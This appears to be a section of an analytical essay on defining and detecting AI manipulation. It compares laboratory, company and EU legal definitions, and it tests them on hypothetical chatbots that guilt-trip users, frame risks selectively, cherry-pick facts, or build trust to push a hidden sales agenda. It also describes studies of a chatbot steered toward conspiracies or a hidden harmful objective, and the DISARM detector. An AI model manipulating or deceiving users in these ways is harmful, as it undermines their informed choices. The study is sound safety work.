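The example may make Priya look more reasonable than she was. If she knew that the chatbot was arguing for one side, she should also have wondered what it had left out. But the experiments measured only how far people's views moved, not what they assumed about the chatbot.

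### Telling people what the chatbot left out

A better experiment would use true facts whose overall balance researchers already know, such as ten facts for a policy and ten equally strong facts against it. One group discusses all twenty with a chatbot and rates the policy. Another hears only the ten in favour, rates the policy, then reads the other ten and rates it again. If people weigh evidence well, the two groups' final ratings should be about the same, because the order of the facts shouldn't matter.

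Suppose support for the policy starts at 50 on a 100-point scale. It stays at 50 in the group that hears both sides and rises to 65 in the group that has the one-sided conversation. How support changes afterward would help distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Support after reading the omitted facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls to about 50 | People weighed the facts they had, and went wrong because some were missing |
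| Stays near 65 | People are holding on to a conclusion that their evidence no longer supports |
| Falls to 40 | People are overcorrecting, perhaps because they resent what the chatbot did |

A further group should read ten irrelevant facts at the second stage. If their support also falls, participants may only be giving the answers they think the researchers want. The researchers should also tell some participants in advance that the chatbot will argue for one side. Those participants ought to change their views less after hearing its arguments. If they don't, they are making the same mistake as the players in Jin and colleagues' game, who weren't suspicious enough of silence.

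Researchers could test emotional appeals in the same way. They could tell some people about a serious risk and others about a trivial one, giving everyone in each group the same facts but adding frightening language for half of them. If the frightening language raised concern about the serious risk to a sensible level and didn't change concern about the trivial one, it would be helping people respond to reasons. If it raised concern about both equally, people would be responding to the language rather than the danger.

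Of the 2026 studies, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* comes closest to this design. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant who talked to the standard model went from 49 to 99 per cent confident that the government controls people with chemicals from aircraft, then dropped to 10 per cent after a similar correction.

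People can clearly give up a belief that a chatbot has talked them into. But the second chatbot corrected false statements without supplying omitted truths, so the result is little evidence about selective disclosure. The second chatbot also argued against the theory, which would change the mind of someone who weighs evidence, but also of someone who believes whoever spoke last. In the fourth study, a chatbot argued against a theory, and correcting its false claims did not restore belief in the theory. This doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of listener either, because nobody had started arguing for the theory.

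Even the better experiment could not show whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone. If support fell back to exactly 50, that would show the listeners could reason well with the facts they had, but they might still have the same complaint against the chatbot that Bob has against Anna.

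## How laboratories and lawmakers define AI manipulation

Someone who buys a phone because a chatbot left out its worst fault may have grounds for complaint even if they reasoned well. Whether a company's policy or the law recognises that complaint depends on how it defines manipulation. Most current definitions set a condition on the target's reasoning. Some also require serious harm, which often matters more than the condition on reasoning.

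Four imaginary systems bring out the differences:

- A companion app tells a user who says goodnight that it will be lonely without her. She feels guilty and stays for another ten minutes.
- A medical adviser tells every patient that an operation fails 10 per cent of the time, and never that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Some patients turn the operation down because of the wording.
- A phone-maker's assistant, which carries the company's name, gives customers only true arguments for the company's phone. It never mentions the poor battery.
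- A money assistant gives excellent advice on budgeting for a year. Its developer plans to use the trust this earns to sell users overpriced insurance, but hasn't tried yet.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the definitions that Google DeepMind's later work builds on. It defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to shape what users believe, prefer or do by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" their decision-making. Rationally persuasive output also shapes what users believe or do, but by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

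This definition refers to the user's reasoning when it mentions biases and degraded decision-making. But a manipulator can misrepresent information instead of exploiting a bias, so the definition can cover Bianca, who reasoned well from planted evidence, as long as a decision based on false information counts as degraded.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to make up her own mind, from outcome harm, which is any damage that follows from what she then believes or does. If an AI gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and she goes on to develop an eating disorder, she suffers outcome harm without process harm. Barnhill's stubborn patient, who took his heart medicine because a nurse flirted with him, had a good outcome, and if he was harmed at all, it was process harm.

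On this view, rational persuasion never causes process harm. The woman who sent Charles to a closed shop is a problem for that claim, since she told him only true and relevant facts. El-Sayed and colleagues seem to recognize this problem, because they list cherry-picking among the persuasive mechanisms that can cause process harm. The phone-maker's assistant therefore supplies relevant facts, as a rational persuader does, but also cherry-picks them, and the two definitions don't settle which matters more.

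They add in a note that arguments in technical language the user can't follow don't count as rational persuasion. This could matter a good deal for chatbots that make 25 factual claims in nine minutes, because a listener who can't assess claims that quickly may be getting only the appearance of evidence.

In their 2026 experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used a definition closer to the philosophers' irrationality requirement. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, and borrow Noggle's term "faulty mental state" for the result. Rational persuasion requires transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny.

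These two definitions don't cover every case. The money assistant has a hidden goal, so its advice isn't rational persuasion. But its users will find the advice sound however closely they scrutinise it, so it isn't obviously manipulation either. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply. If training gave the medical adviser its habit of quoting failure rates, it is unclear who is deliberately doing anything to the patients.

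Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, whereas outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for the target. They care about both because, before releasing a model, a developer can observe how it talks to people but not what will happen to its future users.

### A threshold for severe harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory. It also tracks a lower level of risk in some areas, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

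None of the four systems comes near the threshold, which concerns what someone could do by misusing a model rather than whether a particular conversation is manipulative. The question about reasoning still matters, because the threshold refers to "manipulative capabilities", and an evaluator who measures only how far beliefs move can't distinguish these from ordinary persuasive ability. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

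The distinction may not matter much for a threshold of this kind. Suppose someone used a model to persuade a million people to refuse a vaccine by telling them only about its real side effects. Philosophers could disagree about whether the model had manipulated anyone, but Google would have the same reason to prevent this use either way.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise treats influence and manipulation together as ways AI can do harm by changing beliefs and behaviour. That is sensible in a survey of risks, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do about the phone-maker's assistant.

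### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypasses a person's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion and self-interest when they are accurate and relevant, a condition close to the idea of a fitting emotion. It therefore permits an accurate warning to someone with chest pains but not the companion's plea.

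The constitution also treats it as a bad sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test doesn't depend on the user's reasoning, and it applies directly to the money assistant. Anthropic's honesty rules also forbid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so Anthropic can object to the medical adviser without first deciding whether it manipulates anyone.

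OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that bear on manipulation. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

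In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. The promise doesn't define manipulation. It is among the Spec's "red-line principles", its most basic commitments, which did not change when OpenAI revised the document, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it thinks a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it shouldn't act as if he had already decided not to send it.

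This standard concerns who makes the decision, and only indirectly how well they make it. The angry user may be thinking badly, but whether to send the email is still his decision. The standard therefore rules out some well-meant manipulation that a definition based on faulty attitudes would allow, such as calming him down with an invented story about someone who lost his job over an email.

The standard is less clear about the phone-maker's assistant. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its limits, and a phone-maker would presumably want its assistant to recommend its own phones. The money assistant looks worse under the standard, because OpenAI's description of an earlier version of the Spec included "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as part of helping them make their own decisions.

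### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

European law bans some manipulative AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
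4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition concerns the target's reasoning, and its key word is "informed". A person can think clearly and still be badly informed, so the ban doesn't require structural irrationality. It could cover a chatbot that deceives someone with evidence good enough to fool any careful person.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions. Suppose a lender's chatbot finds people who are about to lose their homes and presses ruinous loans on them. A borrower may fully understand the terms and conclude, correctly, that the loan is her least bad option. She is much like someone who gives in to a friend's credible ultimatum,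 and the ban arguably protects her. But it would be hard to show that the chatbot distorted her behaviour when she chose as well as she could.

The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, explain both conditions further. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends partly on how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A system can use manipulative techniques that nobody designed, such as ones it learned from its training data. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The Act's introductory text adds that ordinary, lawful advertising practices aren't manipulative in themselves, which probably protects the phone-maker.

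Akbulut and colleagues describe the European rules as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. This is only partly true of Article 5(1)(a), since a system that ruins someone with honest and balanced advice doesn't break it. But the requirement of significant harm does exclude many cases, such as the companion whose user lost ten minutes of sleep.

Small harms can add up, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues give for studying manipulation that falls short of significant harm. If a million users each stay on an app for ten extra minutes, together they spend an extra 10 million minutes on it, or about 19 years. A regulator might argue that these users have suffered significant harm as a group, though the argument would be easier to make about heavy users who lose an hour every night.

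A high threshold makes sense for a ban that carries fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It would make much less sense for training a model, because a developer can discourage guilt trips without having to prove that they hurt anyone.

### Verdicts on the four systems

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition. Several verdicts are uncertain because the definitions are.

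| Definition | Companion's guilt trip | "10 per cent fail" | One-sided phone assistant | Money assistant, before any sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Manipulative | Manipulative if the wording exploits a bias | Unclear | Probably not manipulative |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Manipulative | Manipulative if it deliberately gets round patients' reasoning | Probably not manipulative | Neither manipulation nor rational persuasion |
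| Google's threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's constitution | Manipulative | Misleading if it leaves a false impression | Misleading if it leaves a false impression | Suspect, because the plan works only in secret |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably breaks the rules on agency | May break the rules on agency | Probably allowed within limits | Probably breaks the rules on honesty |
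| Article 5(1)(a) | Legal unless the harm is significant | Illegal only if it misleads patients into significant harm | Probably legal | Legal so far |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Illegal only if it exploits, say, a child's age and does significant harm | Illegal only if it exploits, say, a disability and does significant harm | Probably legal | Legal so far |

Whether the medical adviser manipulates patients depends most on whether manipulation requires irrationality. Some patients may refuse the operation because "fail" is a frightening word, in which case the adviser exploits a bias. Others may reasonably but wrongly infer that the operation is riskier than usual. The adviser says the same thing to both groups, so a developer using either of the Google DeepMind definitions would have to study the patients to classify the model's conduct.

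The irrationality requirement matters less in the case of the AI companion, because the user has a faulty mental state whether or not she believes the companion is lonely. Under European law, the verdict depends on how much harm she suffers, so refuting the requirement would not change it.

The Google DeepMind definitions treat the phone-maker's assistant and the money assistant leniently because their users may be reasoning well. The phone-maker has a better defence, since customers can see whose interests its assistant serves. The money assistant lacks that defence because its users falsely believe that it helps them for their own sake, and its developer relies on that belief. Under the widest version of the irrationality requirement, this false belief is enough, but a developer who searched the year's conversations for exploited biases or bad arguments would find none.

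### If the system had to explain itself

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea have proposed a hypothetical disclosure test, which checks whether an influence would still have worked if the influencer had disclosed what they were doing and why. Under this test, the more an influence depends on nondisclosure, the more manipulative it is. Dowding and Oprea treat whether the manipulation was wrong as a separate question.

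The companion's appeal would do badly if its purpose were disclosed, since few people would feel guilty on being told, "I'm telling you I'll be lonely because users who feel guilty stay longer." The medical adviser's wording would also do badly if it chose the failure rate to put patients off, since a patient who knew this would ask for the success rate or work it out. If nobody chose the wording for a purpose, there is less to disclose, but the developer could still tell patients that the model quotes failure rates for good and bad operations alike. Patients who had taken the wording as a hint would then ignore it.

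The test gives a mixed result for the money assistant, and Gorin's Trust Me seems to deserve a similar one. A user who learned of the plan could keep following the budget, because the sums still add up, but would stop trusting the assistant about insurance.

The test works less well for open manipulation. In Cohen's example, a mother's guilt trip works on her daughter even though the daughter understands it completely, so disclosure would change nothing. Likewise, the friend who threatens to end the friendship has already disclosed everything that matters.

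The test also rates some kind acts as manipulative to some degree. Nicole asked Isaac to build her a shelf so that he would feel useful again, and if she had told him why, he might have felt worse than before. Similarly, a chatbot that encourages a nervous learner by starting with questions she can answer might help her less if it told her what it was doing. Defenders of the test can accept these results because it measures how manipulative an act is without settling whether the act is wrong. But a developer who turned the test into an outright ban would end up with a colder assistant.

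People don't always respond sensibly to disclosure, either. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite earlier findings that disclosing a bias can lead people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Others may reject a sound argument on learning that the speaker earns a commission. A developer applying the test must therefore decide whether to ask how real users would react or how reasonable users would.

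### Comparison with a balanced answer

Another test compares what people choose after hearing from the system with what they choose after a balanced presentation. Suppose 60 out of 100 customers buy a phone after talking to the phone-maker's assistant, and 45 out of 100 buy it when the assistant also mentions the battery. Not mentioning the battery raised sales by 15 phones, and researchers can measure that effect without deciding whether the extra buyers were irrational.

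This works well for the medical adviser, because giving both percentages and the usual failure rate is an obvious standard of balance. It is much less useful for the money assistant, whose advice may already be fully balanced.

The drawback of relying on balance is that someone has to define it. A description of a phone that mentions the battery but not the minerals in it might seem fair to most customers, but not to one who cares about mining. Giving both sides equal time doesn't solve this when the evidence strongly favors one side. For example, a chatbot that gave ten arguments for vaccines and ten against would mislead people.

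There may be no neutral starting point. Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. One can compare the altered feeds with the usual one, but Facebook also chose what to show in the usual feed.

Ordinary advocacy fails this test almost by definition. A charity's appeal for flood victims raises more money than a balanced survey of good causes would, but few people think that makes the appeal manipulative. The test would be fairer to the charity if it applied only to systems that present themselves as advisers.

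### Changing the facts

A developer can also check whether a system would make the same case if the facts were different. This check applies the accounts that define manipulation by an influencer's indifference to reasons.

The result of the check depends on what the developer counts as "the same case". The phone-maker's assistant would say the phone's battery was excellent if it were, so its statements do respond to the facts, but it recommends the phone either way. A developer who checks only whether the statements change will pass a system that presents evidence selectively, so the check has to cover the recommendation and what the system leaves out.

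The companion app's developer could vary the user's reason for leaving. A friend who wanted you to stay for a drink would stop asking if you had to catch the last train. An app that pleads just as hard when a user has to collect a child from school isn't responding to her reasons.

The money assistant passes the test for a year, because its budgeting advice changes whenever a user's income does. To detect the manipulation, the developer would have to simulate the whole relationship and then check whether the assistant recommends the insurance to people who don't need it. Long simulations are expensive, and a capable model may detect that the users aren't real.

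This test also counts against advocates, since a defence lawyer asks for an acquittal whatever the evidence. It counts against useful warmth as well. A tutor who tells every struggling pupil that she can learn fractions would say it regardless of small differences in their test scores, and that steadiness is part of what makes it encouraging. A sensible version of the test would allow warmth unless it pushes the user towards a decision that the facts make a bad one.

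### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he defends this right on the grounds that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, as Kantians would emphasise. He also argues that manipulation replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about what is good for them.

The second ground doesn't need the target to be irrational. A phone company knows more than its customer about the phone, but she knows more about how she will use it. If the company controls what she hears, it partly makes the choice for her. The argument is weaker when the outsider knows better. An adviser with a patient's full medical history might sometimes judge better than the patient whether she should have an operation, and then only the argument from dignity would protect her.

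A right against all manipulation would be unworkable. In one of Sunstein's test cases, a father tries to get his adult child to visit by mentioning everything he did as a parent and how little time he may have left, and no court should hear that case. Sunstein also thinks manipulation can be justified, for example when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health.

He suggests a better starting point by comparing liars and deceivers to thieves, who take people's money, time or votes without their consent. Another of his test cases is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and adds $90 a night in fees. A law could require the hotel to advertise the full $290, and an inspector could enforce it by comparing the advertisement with the bill, without asking whether the guests should have known better.

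The same approach would give an AI company fairly clear duties. A companion app might have to let users leave or cancel without pleading with them to stay, and an assistant that sells insurance might have to disclose this before giving financial advice. These rules would apply to both whatever philosophers conclude about irrationality. They would do little about the medical adviser, which takes nothing from anyone and whose fault lies in how it words its advice.

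### Tools that point out manipulation

A developer can warn the user instead of restricting the system. Smith and colleagues built a tool called DISARM that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation with a chatbot. It highlights the wording it flags, explains how that wording might influence the user and identifies the hidden incentive it may serve. The early version looked for 17 tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, and grouped them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

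The researchers tried that version on 12 people before the main experiment. Most ignored a panel with a running list of every tactic because it contained too much information, but they noticed short labels beneath the messages. One participant said the chatbot had seemed to be pushing, "but I didn't know how".

In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Those who had DISARM shifted their beliefs 78 per cent less towards that objective than those who didn't, and also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less reliable.

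Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her, which doesn't require her to reason badly. By that definition, the money assistant clearly manipulates users from the first day, while the phone-maker's assistant doesn't as long as customers know what it is for. But the tool mostly checks the wording for manipulative tactics, and the money assistant's wording contains none. A tool could warn users about that assistant only if it had access to information about the developer's plans.

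Labels for tactics also raise the old difficulty about emotions and reasons. "Only two seats are left" is pressure only if it is false, so a tool that can't check the facts will sometimes flag it when it is true and useful. The tool may also flag good advice from a doctor who mentions a specialist's opinion, because that is an appeal to authority.

The experiment can't show how much damage that would do, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so greater distrust was always an improvement. Participants also learned about both the tactics and the hidden incentive, and learning about the incentive alone may account for much of the effect. Testing the tool with an honest adviser, who sometimes has to mention a frightening risk or a deadline, would show whether users can still take good advice when a warning label appears underneath it.
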